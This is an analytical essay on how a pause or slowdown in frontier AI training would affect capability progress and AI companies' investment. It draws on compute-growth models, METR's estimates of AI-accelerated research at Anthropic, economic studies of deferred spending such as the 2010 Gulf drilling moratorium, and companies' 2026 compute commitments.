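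Whitfill and his co-authors assume that time horizon depends on effective training compute. Software improves according to the same growth law as before, with one important change, which is that experiment compute is the only input to research. When experiment compute grows steadily, software growth settles at a fixed multiple of that rate. If experiments and training take constant shares of R&D compute, this leads to

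growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of R&D compute

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizon. It may seem odd that slower growth in hardware should slow software as well, but in this model research only keeps up with the increasing difficulty of ideas because it gets more and more chips.

c is constant only if a given percentage increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage at every scale. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use much the same methods, so the differences between them mainly reflect compute. They plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales and fitted lines with a shared slope to 30 data points.

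The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks (R² = 0.906). The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use extra computation. When the authors adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.949. They estimate that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon a little less than three times as long.

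The fit is good, but it covers only two model families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks rather than direct measurements. More importantly, it tests only the link between training compute and capability. The predicted effect of a slowdown depends mostly on the claim that software progress depends on experiment compute alone, and comparing models that share the same software can't test that claim.

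The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in 2025. Spending grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast assumes that the slower rate continues after 2030 and that chips keep getting cheaper as before. On this path, AI can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

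The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slow period. For the same reason, the delay grows if extra compute becomes less useful at larger scales, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest. Under that assumption, week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

A slowdown of this kind could happen without any policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect one: investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion, and larger projects take longer to build. Anthropic showed little sign of a slowdown in 2026, when its spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year.

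Taken literally, the formula also implies that if R&D compute stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards zero. Researchers could still find ideas with the chips they had, but at a falling rate. The formula leaves out the transition from one growth rate to another, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of a six-week delay. It also fits a training-only pause badly, because it assumes that experiments and training grow together.

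### Can AI research drive progress without more chips?

Leaving labour out of the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. Whitfill and his co-authors acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the time before one begins. Adding human labour changes the result little. If OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year regardless, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Large numbers of AI systems doing research could change the result a lot. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper for METR on whether AI-accelerated research could sustain itself.

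*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In November they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

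The doubling is a rough estimate, based mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on that index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

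If progress sped up to only 1.1 times the old rate, there would be almost nothing to explain and the link between compute and progress could still hold, but a rate of 2.9 times would cast serious doubt on that link. Readers can't easily judge between these rates because Anthropic, wanting to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

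There are still reasons to take the acceleration seriously. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. He adds that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise unchanged progress, whereas the unreleased models make the faster trend much clearer. For the same reason, outsiders are unlikely to detect the effect of a six-week delay from release dates and benchmark scores. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

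Progress on other measures had sped up earlier. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models released in 2025 at about three and a half months, half the seven months that Whitfill and his co-authors used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So the steady trend behind the 2033 forecast had probably broken before AI was doing much of the research, and a new training method can cause such a break without any change in who does the research.

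### Labour or compute?

METR's 80% figure is a tentative judgement, and Tadepalli thinks it overstates AI's share of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong reason to buy more chips. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but R&D compute also includes compute for experiments. After accounting for the growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli puts AI's own share below half.

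Under Greenblatt's equation, doubling the speed of software progress takes 3.5 times as much effective labour if R&D compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from the company's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, then allowed for coding being only part of research. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is generous to AI, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Doubling labour alone would speed up progress by only about 46%, so if Kwa's estimate is roughly right, more compute has to supply much of the rest of a doubling in speed.

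Tadepalli's explanation doesn't fully justify the rule that progress grows in proportion to compute. Greenblatt's equation has no term for ideas becoming harder to find, so steady growth in R&D compute makes progress accelerate. In Whitfill et al.'s model, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas cancels that acceleration, so steady growth in compute produces only steady progress. For the pace of progress to have doubled in their model, R&D compute would have to have started growing about twice as fast.

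If AI labour can drive software forward with little extra compute, the 2033 forecast is too late, and slowing compute growth would delay progress by less than Whitfill and his co-authors suggest. The factor of six may also be too high, because the AI Futures Model gives experiment compute most of the weight in research during the period of rapid progress. But the estimate of two to three days for a pretraining delay would be too low, because the delayed model would be a better researcher as well as a better product.

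If experiments are the bottleneck, these errors run in the opposite direction. AI agents would soon run short of useful things to do without more chips, so the acceleration that METR found would fade once compute growth slowed. Cutting R&D compute would then slow a company a great deal, while delaying one pretraining run would slow it very little, especially if the chips went to experiments in the meantime.

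The case for limiting R&D compute, which Tadepalli favours, depends less on this dispute than it might seem. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a limit that covers them as well as experiments restricts both of the inputs that might be driving progress. Delaying one training run leaves the existing AI researchers and the experiments running.

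## When investment is deferred, is it cancelled or spent later?

A company that puts off a training run also puts off paying for it. Decades of economic research on deferred spending in other industries suggest that a short delay with a known end mostly postpones the spending. The longer and more open-ended the delay, the more likely the money is to be spent elsewhere or not at all.

### Cancelled, postponed or redirected

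A company that defers spending can cancel it and keep the money, postpone it and spend the money later on much the same thing, or redirect the money now to something else, such as experiments or chips for serving customers.

If a company puts off a $10 billion training run for a year, and computing power per dollar improves by 40% in that time, the same run would cost about $7.1 billion ($10 billion ÷ 1.4).

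| What the company does | Spends this year | Spends next year | Size of the run | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the run | $0 | $0 | none | $10 billion |
| Buys the same run a year later | $0 | $7.1 billion | 1× | $2.9 billion |
| Spends the same budget a year later | $0 | $10 billion | 1.4× | $0 |
| Redirects the money now | $10 billion | $0 | none | $0 |

A company saves money only if it cancels the run or buys the same one later. It might instead spend the $10 billion on something else this year and still buy the postponed run next year, for a two-year total of $17.1 billion. That is more than it would have spent if nobody had asked it to wait.

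In this example, waiting saves the company $2.9 billion, plus a year's interest, but costs it a year's profit from the model. If it expects that profit to be less than the savings, it will put off the run even without a pause. If it expects more, it will wait only because of the pause, and will probably want to start as soon as the pause ends.

### Why companies wait, and why they stop waiting together

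The standard theory of waiting concerns investments that a company cannot undo. Nobody can turn a finished data centre back into cash without a large loss, so there is some value in holding off until more is known. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, worked out when to stop waiting. (The paper appeared in its final form in 1983, long before its author ran the US Federal Reserve.) A company should invest now only if

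cost of delay > chance that news soon reveals a mistake × size of the mistake

Suppose that a six-month delay to a data centre would cost a company $300 million. During those six months the government will decide whether to ban large training runs, and a ban would leave the company $2 billion worse off for having built. If the company puts the chance of a ban at 20%, its expected loss from building now is $400 million, so it should wait. At 10% the expected loss is $200 million, so it should build. The profits it would make without a ban don't affect this expected loss, because the company can still earn them by building later.

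The rule also explains why projects tend to restart together. Companies waiting for the same decision all hear it on the same day.

Bernanke gives the example of a country that imports energy. Foreign producers form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which earn more if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which earn more if it survives. Investors may wait even though both kinds earn something in every period and idle money earns nothing. Suppose the cartel has an even chance of surviving the next period, and investors value income one period ahead at 90% of income today. They will build nothing if, in either case, the worse machine earns less than about 82% of what the better one does. Their money accumulates until the cartel has lasted long enough to look permanent, and then they spend all of it in a burst on energy-saving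 machines.

Higher returns don't necessarily make companies invest sooner. If every machine became far more profitable but the gap in profit between the right and wrong choice grew even faster, investment could stop altogether. So the enormous profits people expect from AI don't guarantee that companies would keep building while a government decided what to do.

Bernanke points out that uncertainty delays investment only if waiting is likely to reduce that uncertainty soon. If a pause has no end date and no decision is coming, companies are very unlikely to learn anything useful by waiting. They then have little reason to hold money back for the paused activity, and they will invest it in whatever looks best now.

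McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, whose final version appeared in 1986, calculated how long a company should hold out. Let V be the value of a project's future profits, which fluctuates, and F the cost of building it. The company should wait until V reaches

F × k ÷ (k − 1)

where k is the positive solution of

½σ²k(k − 1) + αk = ρ

Here σ is the size of the yearly fluctuations in V, α its average growth rate, and ρ the discount rate. If V fluctuates by about 14% a year (σ² = 0.02) with no trend and the discount rate is 2%, then k is 2, and the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents per dollar of its cost because its owner can wait.

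Competition shortens the time a company should wait before investing. McDonald and Siegel consider an "unprotected innovator", whose product may become worthless if a competitor releases a better one. A 10% yearly chance of this has the same effect as adding 10 percentage points to the discount rate, and the company should then build once the project is worth 1.33 times its cost. An AI company that fears being overtaken is in this position, so it has less reason than most to delay voluntarily.

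### The rebound after a shock

In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, Bloom (2009) looked for this pattern in US data from 1962 to 2008. He picked out 17 events that made the stock market unusually volatile, such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. After such an event, industrial production fell by about 1% within four months, then recovered and rose above its trend from about the seventh month. Employment followed a similar course.

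To explain the pattern, Bloom modelled companies that find it expensive to reverse hiring and investment. When uncertainty doubles, they stop hiring and investing. The uncertainty fades with a half-life of two months, and companies then do both faster than usual to catch up. Output is 1% to 2% below trend after about three months, back on trend after about six, and above it for some time afterwards. The capital stock also falls, recovers and overshoots.

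The overshoot in Bloom's simulations came from larger swings in business conditions, which pushed more companies past the point where they hire. Bloom also simulated the fear of volatility without the volatility itself, and investment and hiring fell and then returned to trend without overshooting. A pause would create uncertainty but wouldn't necessarily cause larger swings in business conditions, so on this evidence the backlog would return spending to its old path without a rush beyond it.

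A lasting change in costs or demand has different effects. In Bloom's data, a one-point rise in interest rates reduced production by up to 0.7% over the following two years, and production did not rebound quickly. A pause that permanently changed what companies expected to earn from AI would probably have a similar effect.

Bloom also suggests that a long political debate can itself discourage investment. In November 2001, the Federal Reserve's policymakers noted that investment partly depended on whether Congress would pass new tax incentives. Companies had a reason to wait for the outcome, so the proposed incentives may have discouraged investment for a time. Similarly, a government that spent a year debating a pause might delay some projects even if it never imposed the pause.

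### How readily buyers change their timing

The tax incentives for investment that Congress passed in 2002 provide some of the best evidence on timing. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable income over several years. The new law let them deduct 30% immediately, and a second law raised this to 50% in 2003. The offer expired at the end of 2004. It was worth little for computers and vehicles, which companies could already write off quickly, but it cut the cost of pipelines, power lines and other long-lived equipment by up to about 5%.

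House and Shapiro (2008) used this difference in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*. They forecast investment in 36 types of capital from data up to 2000, and found that the types with the largest tax benefit exceeded their forecasts by the most. For every 1% cut in cost, investment rose by roughly 6% to 14%. In a shorter companion piece, *Investment Incentives and Economic Stimulus* (2008), they put the rise for the most heavily subsidised equipment at perhaps 40%, and concluded that companies would have done most of this extra spending later anyway.

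The rise began in late 2001, before the law passed. Congress had made clear that it would backdate the benefit to September, so companies gained nothing by waiting for the vote. The harm Bloom feared from the debate may therefore have been small for the equipment that benefited most. The terms companies expect seem to matter at least as much as the date a rule takes effect.

Conversely, if a tax on investment rises temporarily, companies put off buying until it falls. A pause works rather like a very high temporary tax on one kind of computation. But House and Shapiro's theory works best for equipment that lasts for decades, which chips don't. Their calculations give the following responses to a temporary 1% subsidy, assuming a supply elasticity of 10, which is about what they estimated.

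| Value the equipment loses each year | Subsidy lasts 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +9.8% investment | +9.5% | +8.7% |
| 10% | +9.1% | +8.4% | +6.3% |
| 25% | +8.1% | +6.7% | +4.4% |

If computing power per dollar improves by 40% a year, an existing chip loses about 29% of its value annually even if it never wears out, so the bottom row is the closest match for chips. Chip buyers still have a strong incentive to shift purchases by a few months, but a much weaker one to shift them by three years. A company that buys no chips for a year falls noticeably behind, whereas one that buys no pipelines for a year still has nearly all its pipelines. The chip buyer therefore has more reason to buy despite the higher price, and a bigger gap to fill afterwards if a rule forces it to wait.

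The effect of ending the tax benefit is less clear. Investment didn't fall sharply in 2005, but House and Shapiro say their theory never predicted that it would, because companies that buy long-lived equipment early can spread the later reduction over many years. Some large projects also had an extra year to qualify, and a similar benefit for small businesses continued.

The evidence from car purchases is clearer. In the summer of 2009, the US government's "cash for clunkers" programme paid $3,500 to $4,500 towards a new car for people who traded in an old one that used a lot of fuel. It lasted a month, cost $2.85 billion and paid towards 677,842 cars. Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, compared places that had many qualifying cars in 2008 with places that had few. They estimate that the programme led to 370,000 extra car purchases in July and August, which implies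 that nearly half of the subsidised buyers would have bought a car that summer anyway. Over the next ten months, people in the places with many qualifying cars bought fewer new cars than people in the other places, which cancelled out most of the increase.

Officials had expected this to take much longer, three to five years according to government estimates cited in Mian and Sufi's 2010 draft, which covers 957 urban areas. The draft's comparison between areas would not detect an effect of the programme that raised or lowered sales equally everywhere. But an unrelated cause could explain the pattern only if it raised sales in the same areas as the programme would, for just two months, and then lowered them there.

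### The 2010 drilling pause

Both of these policies encouraged people to buy early, but in 2010 the US government made an industry wait. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April, killing 11 people, and in late May the government halted deepwater drilling there. According to the Commerce Department's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), the halt gave officials time to work out whether and how drilling could continue safely. That purpose makes the halt a closer parallel to an AI pause than any tax break.

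The ban was due to last until 30 November, but the government lifted it on 12 October, after less than five months. Drilling did not recover quickly, though Offshore's *Gulf activity picks up the pace post-Macondo* recounts that many in the industry had expected it to. The delay arose because companies now had to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed. The first company managed this in mid-February 2011, according to the government's *Status of Gulf of Mexico Well Permits*, nearly nine months after the ban began.

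Figures from the offshore safety regulator, BSEE (2014), show how many new deepwater wells it approved each year.

| Year | New deepwater wells approved | Compared with 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 76 | – |
| 2010 | 32 | −44 |
| 2011 | 38 | −38 |
| 2012 | 112 | +36 |
| 2013 | 57 | −19 |

Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about the industry, attributes the jump in 2012 to the backlog left by the ban. Companies started 91 deepwater wells that year, up from 38 in 2011. But the regulator approved only 36 more wells in 2012 than in 2009, which made up for less than half of the 82-well shortfall from 2010 and 2011, and approvals fell below the 2009 level again in 2013. From 2010 to 2013, the regulator approved 65 fewer wells than it would have at the 2009 rate.

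Drilling returned to its old pace but did not fully make up for what was missed during the ban. UPI (2013) reported a finding by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that deepwater drilling returned to its pre-spill level in 2012. This comparison depends heavily on whether 2009 was a typical year. Drilling in the Gulf as a whole had been declining since 2007, although deepwater drilling had started 2010 strongly, so it is hard to know how many wells companies would have drilled without the ban.

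The recovery still came sooner than some people feared. OE Digital's *Deepwater drilling moratorium delivers a potentially lethal punch* reported a July 2010 warning from Eric Smith of the Tulane Energy Institute that if the ban drove rigs away, it would cripple deepwater drilling in the Gulf for five or six years. Rigs did leave. Green (2011), in *Gulf Drilling*, counted 21 floating rigs in September 2011, down from 33 before the ban, and estimated the loss at about 60 wells and $6.3 billion of spending. Green was writing for the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the oil industry and wanted faster permits. His figures also cover only the Gulf, and rigs that leave can drill in other countries, so some of the $6.3 billion was probably spent elsewhere.

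New rigs then replaced those that had left. Beaubouef (2013), in *Gulf drilling rebounds to pre-Macondo levels*, attributes the recovery to high oil prices, new lease sales and a return to the earlier pace of permitting, and notes that eight newly built floating rigs arrived in 2012. *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* found that employment and wages rose in Louisiana's oil-producing parishes, despite predictions of heavy job losses. This may be partly because the clean-up employed many people.

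### What brings the money back

These cases suggest that deferred spending returns when buyers know when they can act, still want what they planned to buy, and can still pay for it. Car buyers knew the programme would be short, and they still needed cars afterwards. Oil companies had no reliable date for new permits, but the oil was still there and its price stayed high. In Bernanke's example, investment surges only because the money accumulates and nobody withdraws it. Real investors may not wait that long before moving their money elsewhere. If a pause followed an AI disaster that frightened lenders or customers, there might be much less money to spend when the pause ended.

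Uncertainty about when a delay will end is most harmful when nobody expects to resolve it soon. Staff then take other work, equipment is put to other uses, and the original project becomes harder to restart. A six-week delay such as Anthropic's carries little of this risk, even though the company may extend it, because staff who move to safety work can move back in January. After a three-year delay, many of them would have new careers, and the company would have found other uses for its budget.

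### How far training runs resemble cars and wells

Someone who puts off buying a car still buys only one, but an AI company can spend a postponed budget on a larger training run, and cheaper computing makes this tempting. The evidence from cars therefore helps predict whether the money will be spent later, but it is little help in predicting how much computation the money will buy.

Oil wells also differ from training runs in that a company can wait a year and still find much the same oil in the reservoir. A plan for a training run goes out of date, because methods improve and competitors release better models. After a year's pause, an AI company would probably abandon its old plan and spend the money on a new one. The original run would have been cancelled but the spending only postponed, so the budget is a better guide than the run to whether a pause saves money.

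Chips are also much easier to redirect than drilling rigs. A rig has to cross an ocean to find other work, while a company can switch a cluster from training to running experiments or serving customers within days. Pipelines and power lines are even harder to repurpose than rigs. Redirection is therefore likely to be much more common in AI than in any of these cases, especially if the pause covers only training. The theory of irreversible investment applies better to the decision to build a data centre than to the decision to start a run in an existing one.

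Finally, a company can save its money for later but not its computing time, because the hours a chip spends idle can't be recovered. To make up for lost training without giving up other work, the company needs more chips than it would otherwise have had, just as the oil companies needed more rigs. How quickly it can get them depends on what it and its suppliers ordered before and during the pause.

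## What would happen to AI companies' money, chips and data centres during a pause?

A pause in training would not release AI companies from the contracts they have already signed. By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to figures compiled by Bloomberg and reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion was for leases that had not yet begun, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion was for other orders, including equipment, buildings and energy. Alphabet's share was more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier.

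The total is only a rough guide to AI spending. Each company reports its commitments differently, and some of the money is for consumer hardware at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon. Bloomberg's count also leaves out existing debt and leases already in force, which the companies would have to keep paying during a pause.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet as much as $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta as much as $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gave a similar total of $745 billion in July. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means their businesses no longer bring in enough cash to cover both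 running costs and capital spending.

Developers that rent most of their computing power have made long commitments too. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows $900.9 billion in computing commitments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would quickly reduce its profits (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

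### Which costs continue when a run stops

A developer that stops a training run saves little money, because it has already paid for, or committed to pay for, most of what the run needs. Data centre rent is the same whether or not the chips are in use. Power contracts often include a fixed charge for reserved capacity, so the bill falls proportionally less than consumption. The developer still owes interest on its loans. Depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its useful life, also continues. It uses no cash, but it reflects a real loss of value as the chips age and better ones come onto the market.

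A developer saves electricity if its chips sit idle, and it can let short rentals lapse. A small company that rents a few hundred chips by the week can therefore pause almost for free. Pausing is more expensive for the leading developers because they secured their chips with long contracts.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, which cost $50,000 each including a share of the servers, network and building. It borrowed the whole $5 billion at 8% interest and depreciates the assets over six years. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts in use, including cooling, and a quarter of that when idle. Electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

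| Cost over six weeks | Chips working | Chips idle |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $96 million | $96 million |
| Interest | $46 million | $46 million |
| Electricity | $10 million | $2 million |
| Total | $152 million | $144 million |

Leaving the chips idle saves about 5% of the bill. The full cost is $1.51 per chip-hour, which is at the low end of the range Denain and Wu assume, so the invented figures are at least plausible. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer also gives up about $200 million it could have earned by renting the chips out.

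The accounts probably understate the loss in value. If computing power per dollar improves by 40% a year, equipment loses nearly 4% of its value in six weeks. The loss would be $190 million if the entire $5 billion lost value that fast, though the building will hold its value better than the chips.

Anthropic's payments are much larger. Spread evenly over the year, $70.7 billion comes to $8.1 billion every six weeks. If the postponed run would have used a tenth of the computing power this pays for, leaving that share idle would waste about $800 million. At 30%, the waste would be about $2.4 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before its share offering, so it could afford to leave the chips idle for six weeks. A year-long research pause would be harder to afford. If two thirds of the computing power normally goes to R&D, about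 $47 billion worth would need another use.

### Where the freed computing power goes

Leaving chips idle is expensive, so a developer will normally use them for something else, such as serving customers, running smaller experiments or doing safety research.

Larsen and Dean use illustrative percentages to show how a company might reallocate its computing power if it had to limit capabilities research.

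| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers get about 70% of the computing power that Larsen and Dean take from capabilities research in this example.

Serving customers pays well, at least on average. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It spent about $19 billion on computing in that time. If no more than a third of that was spent on serving customers, as in the first half of the year, Anthropic earned more than $5 of revenue for every dollar of computing used to serve them. An extra dollar of such computing would earn less, because the company already serves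 its most eager customers.

A pause's effect on AI companies' income and use of chips depends on how much demand for computing power is unmet. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet demand, even with record capital spending. Computing was getting cheaper, but people's use of AI was growing faster. Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* explains that such shortages can last because companies settle most of a year's supply of computing power years in advance. When a new model becomes popular, they have to take chips from development to serve its users. A training pause would free more chips for this. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. If a lack of chips caused the slowdown, the freed chips would soon bring in more money, but if customers were losing interest, many of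 those chips would go unused.

Smaller experiments bring in no revenue, but they improve the next training run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expects Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the six-week delay. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a two-to-three-day setback implies that the company will make up nearly all of the delay. Both could be right if Amodei means the date of the next model, because the Project's estimate is about dangerous capabilities that may arrive several models later.

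Safety research could gain a lot from even one postponed run. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute during the week in July that the company measured. Giving safety all the chips from a final run that normally takes 10% of R&D compute would raise that share to 16%. Researchers need time to design experiments that use so many chips well, which is one reason it matters that Anthropic is also moving staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of people from the teams that build and run its models before it decided to move more than 100 others.

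A company that uses the chips freed by a pause for customers or experiments has no reason to cut its budget. The extra customers help pay for the chips, and its researchers wanted to run the experiments anyway. The company can start the postponed run later, with chips it takes back or new ones that have arrived in the meantime. Its suppliers may not notice any change in its orders.

A broader pause makes this harder. If a government stopped training and capabilities research at every company, the companies would all offer their spare computing power to customers at the same time. Prices would fall, which would help users but make new data centres less attractive to investors.

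### How long it takes to build more

The time needed to expand depends on how much a company wants to add. Epoch AI's estimates are as follows.

| What the company needs | Scale of spending | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
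| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. This estimate is uncertain, and Epoch AI says the true figure may be as low as four months. Determined companies also sometimes build much faster than usual. xAI, for example, finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years.

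These long lead times mean that a short pause hardly changes building plans. A company that orders a very large data centre today will open it in about two and a half years, so it plans for the computing power it will need then. A six-week pause would take up less than 5% of that time. If the company stopped construction during the pause, it would risk losing its builders and its place in the queue for power equipment.

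A long pause can change plans, but it affects the supply of computing power only after a delay. Suppose a pause lasts from January 2027 to January 2029, companies order no new data centres during it, and each takes two and a half years to build. Data centres ordered before the pause keep opening until the middle of 2029, so computing power grows throughout the pause. The first ones ordered after the pause open in the middle of 2031. No new data centres open in the two years between, just when developers want to expand.

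Companies probably wouldn't stop ordering so completely. If they believed in the 2029 end date, they would order new data centres well before it so they would be ready on time. If they expected an extension, they might not. Chip orders are easier to adjust than construction because chips take only about six months to arrive, so a company could finish a building and leave part of it empty. It could also stop halfway through a very large site, since companies usually build these in phases.

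### Would a pause reduce investment?

Some people expect a pause to shrink the industry by driving away investors and skilled staff. Much of the money in AI comes from investors who think later models will be far more valuable than today's. A ban on building those models would make them doubt this, even if the government called the ban temporary, because governments often extend temporary rules. Venture capital could move to other industries within months. Skilled staff would leave more slowly, but students would choose other careers, and companies would need years to replace the staff they lost.

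The same argument applies to hardware. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for the TPU, a chip that Google designed for AI. If developers bought fewer chips during a pause, chip makers would have less money and less reason to improve them. Developers would then end the pause with worse hardware than they would have had without it, and so with less hardware progress to catch up on.

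Existing models already earn a lot of money. Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs, according to quarterly figures Parekh took from the company's filing, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow at a positive $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. A training-only pause would not restrict these sales. Many businesses have only begun to use AI, so demand could keep growing for some time without better models. Leicht says investors will want to see real effects on the economy before they pay for much larger projects. Companies can demonstrate those effects with the models they have, and a pause would free more chips for this.

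The two sides are partly talking about different things. Current sales may well pay for the computing power AI companies already use, but the companies have committed to much more. Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months equals about $44 billion a year, while its obligations up to the end of 2030 average $106 billion a year. This comparison somewhat understates Anthropic's current revenue, which was rising and was probably well above the nine-month average in the latest quarter. Even so, its sales need to grow a lot just to cover its existing contracts. Alphabet and Meta, which have negative free cash flow, are also building for demand they do not yet have.

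Much of the expected growth depends on better models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve itself and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who bought shares on that basis would have good reason to worry about a long research pause. If a pause stops companies from training a larger model, nobody finds out whether that model would have been worth the money. Investors who want to see returns before each expansion may then hold back.

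A pause of a few weeks or months seems unlikely to reduce chip demand by much, because it would end before customers could change most of their orders, and they could use the chips in the meantime. An industry-wide research pause of several years would probably reduce investment substantially, because today's commitments make little sense without strong growth. Even then, chip production could stay far above its 2025 level while falling far short of current plans.

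Lenders might be the first to pull back. The Information reported on the difficulties of Lambda, which rents out AI chips. Lambda's Fisher, who used to raise money for cable networks, finds lenders warier of chips because chips last about six years, while cables last for decades. Lenders also worry that demand comes from only a handful of large customers. Fisher thinks they exaggerate both problems and points out that Lambda's public cloud has more than 10,000 customers. But a two-year pause would use up about a third of the chips' life, so a lender whose borrower relied on training customers would have a strong reason to ask for better terms.

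### Market reactions in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, financial markets had several chances to react to the idea of a slowdown, including Amodei's first call for one in September. From 6 October to 20 November, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 47.5%, while the Nasdaq index fell by 17.9%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

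The fall is consistent with investors fearing that a pause would ruin the market for chips, but they had plenty of other reasons to sell. *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026) links the selling to growing doubts about whether AI makes economic sense. Nvidia also lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November. In *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO just got harder after Jensen Huang’s dramatic exit* (Garfinkle, 2026), investors said that Anthropic's own business was intact. There is no good way to separate the effect of Amodei's essay from these other factors, and any effect it had on Nvidia was probably small.

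Anthropic raised $81 billion in the middle of the slump, in the largest share offering on record. Trading began on 19 November, the day Euronews published *Anthropic's record IPO lands as Nvidia suffers worst run since 2008* (2026). By then Amodei had been calling for a slowdown for two months, and Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The offering shows that a company can postpone a run, tell investors about it and still raise a great deal of money, although investors might have paid more without the delay.

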